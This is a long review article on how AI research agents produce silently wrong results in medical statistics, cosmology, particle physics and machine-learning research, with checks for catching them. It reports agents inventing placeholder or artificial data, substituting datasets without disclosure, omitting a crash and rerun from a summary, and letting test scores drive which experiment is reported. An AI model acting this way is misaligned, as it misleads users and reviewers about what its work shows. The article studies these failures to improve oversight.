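The quality of a plan was a poor predictor of the quality of the code that followed. The most precise plan, from a Chat run, called for entering vision in the regression per five letters and leaving out the injection count, but the script entered vision as categories and crashed. The most detailed plan, from a Cowork run, also excluded the injection count, but its script included the variable and the ratio fell to 1.329. The least specific plan, from another Cowork run, led to the right cohort and a ratio of 1.427, the best result of the nine.

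Wu and colleagues claim only that planning and coding skills did not go together in their sample of nine plans, which is too small to show that the two are unrelated. They suggest that language models produce prose and code through separate processes, but they also mention limits on how much text the model can consider at once. A simpler possibility is that no step in these runs compared the finished script with the plan. Plans can help when a harness uses them, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Chen and Arifuzzaman's tests, but a supervisor who has approved a plan still has to check the regression formula in the script.

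### Why agreement between repeats proved little

Researchers often repeat a run to see whether they can trust the result. If the six Chat and Code runs had each used the strict inequality independently, with a probability of one in ten, all six would have used it about once in a million tries. All six used it because their errors were not independent. Each session was new, but the model, request and data were the same, as was the model's tendency to write a strict condition when the request left the boundary open. A majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong cohort by seven to two.

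Comparing different versions of Claude is a better test, and it would have exposed the cohort error, since two of the three Cowork runs had 5,978 eyes. But it can still miss errors. With the supplied plan, one run each in Chat, Code and Cowork gave hazard ratios of 1.260, 1.264 and 1.261, which agree closely but are all about 12% below the reference.

Agreement between the runs may also have hidden a larger discrepancy. Every completed run put the median time that an eye stays at 70 letters or better at 0.54 years, but the abstract published with the data gives 1.1 years. Wu and colleagues take the consistency of the medians as a sign that the Kaplan–Meier step may be dependable. Both figures might be right if they use different rules for when an eye has lost good vision. The 17 matching results can't settle whether the rules differ, because the runs may all have used the same one.

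When agents disagree, as they did in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the user at least learns that the request left something open. Matching results from one model could come from a correct analysis or a shared mistake.

### From the log to the written conclusion

Wu and colleagues compared each run's summary of results with its log, line by line, and found that the agent copied the numbers, including wrong ones, accurately in nearly all cases. One Chat run's code defined the cohort for the second outcome incorrectly, and the run's summary accurately described that incorrect cohort.

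When the researchers asked Claude about the original study in sessions without any files, it gave the published cohort size of 5,978 and the ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of a web search. It could not recall the column names or the script. In the analysis runs, when its code returned 5,794 eyes, it reported that number. This is good evidence that the agent reported computed results rather than remembered ones. It also means that no run checked its cohort against the published one.

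One summary was misleading about where its numbers came from. After the script with the vision categories crashed, the agent corrected the analysis and reran it. The summary gives the rerun's results, including the concordance of 0.700, without mentioning the crash or the change. The original script could not have produced those results. Wu and colleagues recommend checking that the summary, script and log come from the same run.

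The agent also wrote 17 longer narratives with clinical conclusions. A clinician rated each on whether it interpreted the findings correctly, whether its clinical advice followed from them, and whether it matched the main findings of the original paper. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria. In the table of ratings, four had a minor issue on one criterion and three had minor issues on two, although the article's text lists all seven as having a minor issue on one. The other two had errors that could mislead a doctor.

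In one of these runs, the agent concluded that aflibercept, one of the injected drugs, was better than the alternative at getting eyes to 70 letters, a difference the original study did not find. The run's hazard ratio for starting vision was almost exactly right, so a reviewer who checked only that number would have seen no problem.

The other came from the Python run with too many rows. Its analysis of the second outcome reversed the effect of starting vision, and the agent wrote in its narrative that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called the association paradoxical and offered an explanation, but did not go back to the code. An ophthalmologist would probably have suspected an error at once, because there is no obvious reason why better starting vision should make good vision harder to keep.

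The ratings are a poor guide to whether an analysis was correct. Three of the eight satisfactory narratives are based on the smaller cohort, and four others come from runs that included the injection count in the formula. Two Code runs with identical results received different ratings because one narrative mentioned an association that the original paper doesn't report.

The third criterion can also penalise a result that is right for the data the agent had. One run lost marks for finding no significant effect of age on the first outcome, whereas the original study found one. But according to R Documentation's *amd {eyedata}*, the original analysis used age as a continuous variable, which the public file does not include, so an exact match may have been impossible.

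### An imperfect answer key

All these comparisons assume that the reference analysis is right, but it has faults too. When Wu and colleagues tested the reference model, several important variables, including starting vision, violated Cox regression's assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. The advantage of starting five letters better therefore changes over time, and the hazard ratio of 1.434 is a kind of average over the whole follow-up. McGuinness and colleagues note that small violations do little harm but clear ones call for a different model.

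The original script also did not account for clustering by patient. This is less serious for the comparison, because the usual correction changes the confidence intervals and p-values but not the hazard ratios. It therefore can't explain why some runs gave 1.22 and others 1.43.

The agent used the same kind of unclustered model in all the runs. It mentioned the assumption of a constant ratio in only one run and never tested it. If an agent had tested the assumption and switched to a better model, it might have found a different ratio, which would have counted as a deviation from the key. A match with the key shows that an agent reproduced the published analysis, including its weaknesses.

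The study also covers only one model and one dataset, which the original researchers had already cleaned, so it may understate the errors an agent would make with raw hospital records. With three runs per combination, differences between Chat, Code and Cowork could easily be due to chance. The strict inequality may be specific to Sonnet 4.6. The evidence for how the errors arose is stronger than the evidence for how often they occur, because the researchers found each error in the code.

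### Countermeasures

Wu and colleagues sort the errors by the stage where they arose: in the plan, between plan and code, between code and results, or between results and narrative. They pair each type with a remedy, and some of these remedies can be roughly checked against their runs.

Stating exactly who belongs in the cohort worked in seven of eight runs. The advice to give a reason for every exclusion looks weaker, because the supplied plan reportedly gave those reasons and the injection count still ended up in the formula. Another recommendation is to use Chat when precision matters, although the most precise Chat plan was the one whose script crashed. Naming the programming language and checking the number of rows take little effort, and the row check would have given a reviewer a chance to catch the inflated concordance.

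In a follow-up, the researchers tested one remedy by telling the agent to run diagnostics and fix any violations it found. It carried out the checks in 17 of 18 runs. The article gives this figure in one place for tests of the constant-ratio assumption and in another for a check of whether the variables overlap too much to separate their effects. The second check matters because the choice of drug was tied to the period in which a patient was treated. Sonnet 4.6 evidently could run these tests, much as the models in LeakBench could exclude late variables once somebody mentioned the prediction time. However, the figure counts completed checks, which don't guarantee that the agent then chose a better model.

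## Wrong numbers from scientific code in astrophysics and particle physics

Physics code depends on many conventions that aren't visible in the numbers, as the per-letter scale of the hazard ratio wasn't in the eye-disease analysis. An agent that misses a convention can be wrong by a factor of 100,000 without raising an exception. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent built for cosmology, on 18 astrophysical tasks. On the 14 tasks with a reference curve, it scored 0.85 out of 1 when it could look up the software's documentation and 0.15 when it couldn't. Without the documentation, its most common failure was code that ran but returned a wrong curve.

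### Fourteen calculations with CAMB

The 14 tasks concern the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Its power spectrum shows how strongly its temperature or polarisation varies at each angular scale. Cosmologists label these scales by the multipole ℓ, with larger ℓ meaning smaller angles. A program called CAMB computes the spectrum from inputs such as the Hubble constant, and the agent must write Python code that calls CAMB correctly and saves the spectrum.

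Rawat and Flek ran each task ten times on three systems, for a total of 420 runs. In this "one-shot" workflow, the agent doesn't plan or review its work in stages. A run scores zero unless its output file covers at least 95% of the reference range with at least 95% of the reference number of points. Otherwise the score is the accuracy of the inputs multiplied by the accuracy of the curve. Half of the curve's accuracy comes from Lin's concordance correlation (not the concordance of a Cox regression):

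CCC = 2 Cov(ŷ, y) / [Var(ŷ) + Var(y) + (mean of ŷ − mean of y)²],

where ŷ is the agent's curve and y the reference. It equals 1 only if the two curves coincide.

| System | Usable output file | Input accuracy | Curve accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single call | 0.09 | not listed | not listed | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

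The systems failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini alone produced no usable file in 91% of runs, which a user would notice. CMBAgent without documentation produced no usable file in 38% of runs, but in about 47% it used roughly correct inputs and produced a wrong curve.

The comparison between the two versions of CMBAgent is fairly clean because only access to the documentation changed. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is less clean because Rawat and Flek write in their conclusion that all three systems used that model, but say elsewhere that CMBAgent ran with its default models. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024, and a current model may be able to use CAMB correctly with less help from the documentation.

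### A factor of 100,000 and a flat line

With the documentation, CMBAgent failed only two tasks, scoring 0.09 on Task 10 and 0.02 on Task 14. Its overall score was 0.85, so the other twelve tasks must have averaged about 0.98.

Task 10 asked for a spectrum C_ℓ that combines several CAMB results. According to CAMB's *Calculation results*, a page of the software's documentation, the program by default returns a rescaled version,

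D_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1) C_ℓ / 2π,

unless the user sets the option raw_cl to true. In most runs the agent left the option out. The rescaling factor is 0.95 at ℓ = 2, about 1,600 at ℓ = 100 and about 159,000 at ℓ = 1,000, so the curve starts almost correctly and ends far too high. Comparing a single value at high ℓ with a published spectrum would have exposed the error.

In every run of Task 10, the agent also left out the contribution of gravitational waves from the early universe to the B-modes, a swirling pattern in the polarisation. This omission is harder to see because the remaining curve still looks like a spectrum. One way to detect it is to rerun the code with a different gravitational-wave strength in the inputs. If the curve doesn't change, the contribution is missing.

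Task 14 involved delensing, which removes the distortion that the gravity of intervening matter adds to the radiation. The agent correctly computed the delensing efficiency at each angular scale ℓ, but then averaged the values into one number. If the efficiencies at three scales were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it would report 0.6 for all three, which is a flat line. A flat line has no covariance with the reference, so its CCC is zero. A plot would have revealed the error. By the published formula, however, a flat line at the right average still earns at least 0.1 for curve accuracy, so a score of 0.02 suggests that most runs had another fault.

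Rawat and Flek attribute both failures to the documentation, which they say doesn't prescribe unit conventions or later processing for these quantities. That is hard to reconcile with CAMB's documentation page, which gives the default scaling under the heading "IMPORTANT". The agent may have retrieved another part of the documentation, or the request may not have made clear which version of the spectrum to return.

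### Four open-ended analyses

For the other four tasks, CMBAgent used its "deep research" workflow, in which several specialised agents plan, carry out and criticise an analysis. In each task, the agents had to estimate a physical quantity and its uncertainty using MCMC, which samples combinations of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. Rawat and Flek ran each task five times and compared the results with published values.

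In the first task, the agent fits a table of supernova distances with two free parameters, the Hubble constant H₀ and the share of dark energy in the universe. The four completed runs gave an average dark-energy share of 0.722, close to the published 0.720. One run also reported H₀ = 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s/Mpc as a measurement, but these data can't measure H₀. They show how supernova distances change with redshift, but absolute distances also require the supernovae's true brightness, and the table has no independent evidence of that.

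The agent's value for H₀ probably comes from the table itself, whose distances already rest on an assumed brightness. If so, the agent recovered somebody else's assumption and reported it as a result. *A new analytical solution for the distance modulus in flat cosmology* (2019) also uses this catalogue and sets H₀ to 70. Rawat and Flek attribute the value to the agent's starting assumption that H₀ lies anywhere between 50 and 90. That can't be right, because this assumption alone would give an uncertainty of about 11.5, not 0.34.

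A simple test would have shown the problem. The table lists distances as distance moduli,

μ = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs),

and at a given redshift d is proportional to 1/H₀. Adding 0.1 to every modulus, as a slightly different assumed brightness would, changes the fitted H₀ from 70 to 70 × 10^(−0.02) = 66.8 and leaves the dark-energy share as it was. Rawat and Flek also fault the agent for treating H₀ as a free parameter without authorisation, but their prompt explicitly asked for it. The agent's fault was that it did not warn the user.

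In the second task, the agent estimates the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the speed at which its gas and stars orbit. The published logarithm (base 10) of the mass, in units of the Sun's mass, is 11.97 ± 0.15. One run returned 12.90, which is 8.5 times the published mass, with an uncertainty of only about 0.06. It also returned a dark matter concentration of 1.19, compared with a published 6.8 ± 2.0. Rawat and Flek consider concentrations below 2 unphysical. The fitted curve still looked acceptable next to the data, because a large, diffuse cloud of dark matter can produce orbital speeds similar to those from a smaller, denser one.

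Repeating the run would have helped here, unlike in the eye-disease analysis, because the five mass estimates ranged from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9, a factor of about 800. If the data merely left the mass uncertain, each run should have reported a wide range. The narrow range suggests that the script had another error or that the sampling stopped too early. In one run the agent mentioned elongated contours, a sign of the trade-off between mass and concentration, but it gave no warning about its estimates in any run.

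The third task concerns the mass at which the relation between planets' masses and radii changes slope. The published value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. One run reported a logarithm of 4.94, which Rawat and Flek treat as on an inconsistent scale. If the logarithm is to base 10, the mass is about 87,000 Earth masses, a quarter of the Sun's mass. If it is a natural logarithm, which Python's log function returns by default, the mass is 140 Earth masses and agrees with the published value. The analysis may therefore have been right, with only the base of the logarithm left unstated.

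### Numbers without units

Unit errors produce no error message because a Python variable that holds a distance doesn't record its unit, and the program multiplies and divides the number regardless. A variable that holds a logarithm, such as 4.94, doesn't record its base either.

Astronomers estimate the distance of a nearby galaxy by dividing its recession velocity, the speed at which it moves away as the universe expands, by the Hubble constant. For a velocity of 2,998 km/s and a constant of 70 km/s per megaparsec (Mpc, about 3.26 million light years), the distance is

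2,998 / 70 = 42.8 Mpc.

If the file lists velocities in metres per second but the script reads them as kilometres per second, it divides 2,998,000 by a Hubble constant of 70 km/s/Mpc and gets a distance of about 42,800 Mpc. The edge of the observable universe is only about 14,000 Mpc away. For a catalogue of nearby galaxies, a runtime check that rejects distances above, say, 1,000 Mpc would stop the analysis.

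The same check misses a more ordinary mistake, which is reading a distance in Mpc/h as if it were in Mpc. Many catalogues use Mpc/h, where h is the Hubble constant divided by 100, so that users can insert their own value. With h = 0.7, an entry of 30 Mpc/h means 30 / 0.7 = 42.9 Mpc. A script that reads it as 30 Mpc gets a distance that is 30% too low but looks normal. The error grows in later steps because luminosity depends on the square of the distance and volume depends on the cube. A galaxy's luminosity comes out 51% too low, and a volume comes out 66% too low.

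An independent estimate would catch the missing h. If the file also contains velocities, the script can use them to compute each distance a second way, and a consistent ratio of about 0.7 between the two estimates across galaxies would point to the error. An agent's own check is less useful if it relies on the same reading of the column. For example, an agent that recomputes the distance from the luminosity it calculated will get 30 Mpc again. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, lists such circular verification among the typical failures of rigour.

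### What unit-aware software catches

Unit-aware software, such as the Python packages Pint and astropy.units, stores a unit with each number. It raises an exception if a script adds a distance to a velocity, and it converts between compatible units. A velocity of 2,998,000 labeled "m/s" therefore gives the correct distance of 42.8 Mpc.

But the software relies on the agent to label each column correctly. If the agent loads the same column and attaches "km/s", the software returns 42,800 Mpc without raising an exception. If the agent attaches "Mpc" to the catalogue's 30 Mpc/h, the units in every later formula are consistent, but the results computed from that distance are wrong. The software still makes review easier, because a reviewer only has to compare each column's label with the file's documentation instead of checking the units in every formula.

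CAMB returns its spectra as plain arrays, so the script has to attach the units. By default, the matter power spectrum, which describes how unevenly matter fills space, is in (Mpc/h)³. A value of 1,000 in that unit is about 2,900 Mpc³. One option controls whether h appears in the units of the spectrum, and another controls whether it appears in the units of the scale at which CAMB evaluates the spectrum, so it is easy to change one and forget the other.

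Some conventions don't affect units, so unit-aware software would miss errors in them. It would have accepted the error in Task 10, because ℓ is a pure number and C_ℓ and D_ℓ therefore have the same unit. It would also have accepted the natural logarithm.

### Zero weights in a Higgs analysis

*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) records how often each kind of failure occurred in a particle physics agent. The agent analyses public data from the ATLAS detector at CERN to find Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. A supervisor model writes instructions, a coder model turns them into a script, and the supervisor reviews the output and can send it back up to five times.

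An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro ran each of three analysis stages 219 times. It succeeded in 58% of runs at preparing the data, 88% at separating Higgs events from background, and 74% at sorting events into categories. The percentages in the table come from the published counts.

| Kind of failure | Failures out of 175 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All data weights set to zero | 41 | 23.4% |
| Intermediate file not found | 36 | 20.6% |
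| Function called incorrectly | 30 | 17.1% |
| Runnable code that misreads the request | 28 | 16.0% |
| Invented placeholder data | 23 | 13.1% |
| Wrong name for a data column | 9 | 5.1% |
| Other | 8 | 4.6% |

Missing files, wrong column names and incorrect function calls usually raise an exception. Zero weights, placeholder data and misread requests, which account for 92 failures (53%), may not raise one. The split was similar for CMBAgent without documentation, which produced wrong curves somewhat more often than unusable files, although the two studies define their categories differently.

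Weights matter because physicists simulate far more events than they expect to observe. If 100,000 simulated events stand for 50 expected real ones, each gets a weight of 0.0005, and the weights add up to 50. If they are all zero, the simulation predicts no Higgs bosons. The study measures how clearly the signal stands out by

Z = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s]),

where s and b are the weighted numbers of signal and background events. With s = 0 and some background, the formula returns Z = 0, a valid number. In the study the zeros did not reach this formula, because each stage started from correct files, but in a continuous analysis they could. Checking that the weights add up to more than zero would have caught all 41 cases and requires very little physics.

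Placeholder data are more serious because they can pass such a check. An agent that can't find the measured values may generate artificial ones so the script can finish. *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers, also reports that some agents fabricated data when their code produced none. A later section covers invented results in papers written by agents.

The third category of silent error is less clear-cut. In one logged run, Claude Sonnet had to add boundaries between categories until the latest one improved Z by less than 5%. Its script finished normally and the supervisor approved it after one round, but it failed against the answer key because it had placed one boundary too many. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues attribute the extra boundary to a starting value that the reference solution stores in its list of Z values and the agent's script did not. But the request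 asked for the value after each added boundary, so the agent's reading was at least defensible. Its final Z was also higher, at 0.936 compared with 0.899.

The share of failures in each category is approximate because outputs had to match the answer key exactly, a language model sorted the failures from the logs, and each failure got only one category. The shares also describe a single model from 2025. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues tested 19 other models, but only about ten times per step.

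### Time steps and other numerical settings

A simulation can have the right equations, constants and units and still give a wrong number because its steps are too coarse. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current value. After one unit of time, exactly e⁻¹ = 0.368 remains. The simplest numerical method multiplies the quantity by (1 − step size) at each step:

- with 2 steps, 0.5² = 0.250, which is 32% too low;
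- with 10 steps, 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, which is 5% too low;
- with 100 steps, 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, which is 0.5% too low.

All three programs run without an error. The usual test is to make the steps smaller until the result stops changing, which physicists call convergence. An agent has to decide to run that test, since a single simulation doesn't show whether the steps were small enough.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from Paimon, an agent that simulates the motion of atoms. If the request specifies a time step of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 does little harm, but using 3 distorts the thermodynamic results without crashing the simulation. A reviewer can find that error only by reading the script.

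Convergence doesn't guarantee a correct result either. Experts who read physics simulation logs for *SimulCost* (2026) found models that stopped as soon as a simulation converged and ignored other signs of trouble, such as physical anomalies. Models also tended to reuse the same values for some settings. For one parameter in fluid-flow simulations, Llama 3 70B picked 1.5 in all 134 cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 117, although the reference value was 1.0 in 87% of the cases. Both models are old. The benchmark also scores how much computation a simulation uses, so a setting that differs from the reference doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

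### Few counts of unit errors

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report how often agent-written scientific code contains errors in units, constants or convergence, even when they describe such errors as important. For example, *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a study of agents that plan spacecraft trajectories, identifies inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error. Scripts mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, but the paper does not report how often such errors occurred.

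*CMPhysBench* (2025) counted unit errors and found at most six per model, less than 2% of any model's errors. But the models it tested answered questions about condensed-matter physics and did not write code for files with undocumented columns, so the low figure may not carry over to agents.

Broader error categories can hide unit errors. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests repairs to scientific software, sorts 58 errors by Claude Opus 5 into four groups. The largest group, with 24 errors, covers missing or wrong scientific knowledge, which could include a wrong constant. In *HALO* (2026), a study of agents that design optical devices, 34 of 348 failures came from a wrong setup or a wrong range of test values, a category that also combines several kinds of mistake.

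Automatic detection is also harder than it may seem. Rawat and Flek planned to flag a unit error whenever the CCC exceeded 0.8 but the curve's height was clearly off. If an agent's curve is k times the reference, however, the CCC can be at most

2k / (k² + 1),

which falls to 0.8 at k = 2 and to 0.002 at k = 1,000. The flag can therefore catch a curve that is slightly less than twice too high, but not one that confuses metres with kilometres.

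## Selection on test results by two AI scientist systems

A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct, if the agent tried many versions of an experiment and reported only the best one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which first appeared in September 2025, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested for this error and three related ones in two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. In one test, they swapped the test scores within sets of five finished experiments so that the weakest experiment had the best score. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, then picked the weakest experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none when the test scores were left unchanged.

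The AI Scientist v2 comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and Agent Laboratory comes from the chip maker AMD and Johns Hopkins University. Luo and colleagues ran both systems with their default language models, except that they replaced the deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3-mini. These models are much older than current ones, so the error rates below are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

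### An invented task

The systems had to design an algorithm that classifies sequences of symbols by whether they satisfy a hidden rule. Each symbol is one of four shapes in one of four colours. The rule might be that a sequence contains more circles than squares.

Luo and colleagues invented this task and generated the sequences themselves, so no language model could have seen the answers or a published score during training. With a famous dataset, a system might score well from memory, or prefer that dataset only because of how often it appears in the literature. Generating the data also let the researchers set each dataset's difficulty and its share of wrong labels.

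### Choosing the benchmarks

In the first experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets to evaluate their algorithm on. The datasets had five levels of difficulty, and the instructions gave a reference accuracy for each, presented as the best result so far. A researcher who wanted to look good would pick datasets with high reference accuracies. In a control condition, Luo and colleagues removed these accuracies from the instructions.

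Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list, regardless of their order. Random selection would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. Without the reference accuracies, the share was 79.6%, so the system wasn't selecting datasets because they were easy. It also wasn't selecting them to suit the research question.

The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets when it could see the reference accuracies. Luo and colleagues had it write, but not carry out, 1,000 research proposals with the accuracies shown and 1,000 without them. Roughly a third of the proposals named specific datasets. Easy datasets made up 47.1% of the choices when the system saw the accuracies and 18.0% when it did not, compared with 20% for an even spread across the five difficulty levels.

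Under the instructions, the systems had to justify their choice of datasets partly by how they fit "your algorithm's strengths", which almost invites a favourable selection. But that wording can't explain the difference between the two conditions if the only change was removing the reference accuracies.

### Scores above the ceiling

The second experiment tested for leakage, specifically whether the systems used test data while developing their algorithms. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. An algorithm that applies the hidden rule perfectly is marked wrong on every flipped label, so it scores 80% when 20% are flipped. Only an algorithm that has somehow learned the flipped labels can score clearly higher on the same data.

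In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 100% three times and 97.48% once, although wrong labels in the data set a ceiling of 80% or 70%. Luo and colleagues found that the system had evaluated its algorithm on a small part of the data or on a dataset it had generated itself, and that leakage was not the cause. A generated dataset may contain no wrong labels, so the ceiling no longer applies. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the substitution.

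Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling only once, scoring 71% in a run that used a subset of the data. In another run it replaced the dataset with an artificial one, giving faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. It disclosed neither change in the resulting papers. It reported an accuracy of 66% for the run with artificial data, which is below the ceiling and looks normal, so the score alone would not have revealed the substitution.

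The instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they stated that the test labels were withheld but also required the systems to report a test accuracy. A system that took the first part literally might well have made its own test set, but it should still have told the reader that it had.

Luo and colleagues therefore report no use of test data in training or tuning, but their method could have missed some. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 algorithms had a test accuracy below 60%, and any of those scores would have stayed under the ceiling even if leakage had raised it by ten points.

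Some accounts of the study claim more than the paper supports. In a short conference talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems peek at test data, and the talk's written summary repeats the claim. The simplest explanation is that she was summarising the leakage experiment, which found a different problem. The claim would be right in a looser sense, because the fourth test shows that both systems let test scores influence which experiment they selected.

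The versions of the paper also differ in tone. The NeurIPS abstract lists all four vulnerabilities and then reports the presence of "such vulnerabilities", while the full paper's abstract mentions several failures of varying severity. The best evidence for the narrower reading is that Luo and colleagues had to plant examples of leakage by hand when they needed them later in the study.

News reports mostly concern the substituted data. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) correctly describes the impossible accuracies and the artificial datasets. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* uses the word "misconduct", and a report from the magazine *Science*, reposted by Library Learning Space, includes "making up data" among the systems' offences. Luo and colleagues describe experiments that the systems ran on artificial data, sometimes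 without disclosing it, whereas "making up data" could suggest that the systems invented their results.

### Choosing a metric

For the third experiment, Luo and colleagues invented two measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by the number of different shapes in it, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Suppose an algorithm misclassifies a sequence with four shapes and one colour, and correctly classifies a sequence with one shape and four colours. Its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/5, and its colour-weighted accuracy is 4/5.

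Neither measure is better, and they give nearly the same result on clean data. The researchers then flipped 30% of the test labels either among the sequences with four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or among those with four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. A system that picked its metric to make its results look good would report only the score that fell less.

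Neither system followed that pattern. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse than colour-weighted accuracy did. When the instructions listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both measures in 17 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in three. Its logs show that it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results to compare.

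The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape measure in two. In the other 16 it used something else instead, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found unexplained choices but no intentional misuse. The main lesson is that the order of a list evidently affected a scientific result when it should not have.

### Choosing among finished experiments

Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to decide which ones to develop further or include in the paper. This component, which Luo and colleagues call the reward function, receives the plan, the code and all the results, including the test scores. Machine learning researchers usually choose between candidates on validation data and use the test set only once, after the choice.

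To find out whether test scores affect which experiments the systems choose, the researchers collected 20 research projects from each system and took five experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which the best experiment had the worst test score, the second-best had the second-worst, and so on. Nothing else changed, so a reward function that did not use test scores would select the same experiments in both versions. Each system judged each version of each set ten times.

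| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

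After the swap, Agent Laboratory still chose the best experiment more often than any other, but much less often than before. The AI Scientist v2 mostly chose according to the test scores. A careful researcher who saw an experiment do badly on training and validation data but very well on test data would look for a bug before reporting it.

The swapped sets are artificial. In ordinary projects the validation and test scores usually agree, so the system would often choose the same experiment with or without the test scores. The trials show that test scores influence the choice, but they don't measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper.

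This fault may also persist with newer models, because it comes from the design of the harness. A newer model in the same harness would still see the test scores. It might ignore them, but it is safer to withhold them until the system has made its choice.

### The best of 20

How much selection inflates a score depends on the size of the test set and the number of candidates. Suppose an agent trains 20 variants of a model, each of which is right in exactly 70% of new cases, and scores them on independent test sets of 1,000 cases. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

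√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145,

or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore show about

70 + 1.87 × 1.45 = 72.7%.

An agent that reports the best test score among 20 equally good variants will appear to have gained 2.7 points over a baseline of 70%. With only 100 test cases, the best variant would score about 78.6%, and with 10,000 it would score 70.9%.

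The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are unrelated. In practice, variants of one model that share a test set tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less and the inflation is smaller. If some variants are better than others, part of the winner's lead is also real. Choosing the winner on validation data and then scoring it once on the test set shows how much. In the example, the winner would score 72.7% on the validation data and, on average, 70% on the test data.

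Luo and colleagues used test sets of 10,000 sequences and groups of five candidates. By the same arithmetic, choosing the best of five equally good candidates with 70% accuracy would add only about half a percentage point. In this task, the undisclosed change of dataset therefore distorted the reported results far more than selection could have.

### What an auditor can see

A reader of the finished paper sees only the winning experiment. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit the systems' projects. For each of the four pitfalls they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model first judged the projects using only the task description, the paper and rules for recognising the pitfall, then judged them again with the logs and code.

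| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Since half of the projects contained the pitfall, guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper alone was almost useless to this auditor, but the run record helped with all four pitfalls. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper that an AI scientist system produces.

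The way the examples were made may explain part of the gap. For the examples of leakage, the researchers changed a project's code so that the training data included the test set, and altered the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no sign of the leakage for the auditor to find. Real leakage might at least produce a suspiciously high score in the paper.

At 74% accuracy, the auditor also could not replace an editor's reading of the run records, though it could help the editor decide which to read first. With the full record, it caught 78.3% of the flawed projects but raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 submissions were flawed, it would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so most of the flagged submissions would be sound. Stronger models may do better now.

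### Running the agent on shuffled data

The experiments on the AI scientist systems relied on the researchers knowing how the data were generated. An ordinary user doesn't know this, but can still create a case with a known answer by destroying the relations in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffle each column of a table independently, which breaks every relation between the columns, and ask the agent the same question about the shuffled table. If the agent still finds an effect, it is responding to something other than the data.

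The agent answers a yes-or-no question with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Rewolinski and colleagues run the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. In both sets, they also make changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, giving the columns neutral names, or starting the question with a strong opinion for or against.

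They then apply two checks. The Yes check requires the average answer on the real data to be above 50 by more than chance would explain. The Overlap check compares the two distributions of answers through

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

which is 0 if the distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold that the user can change.

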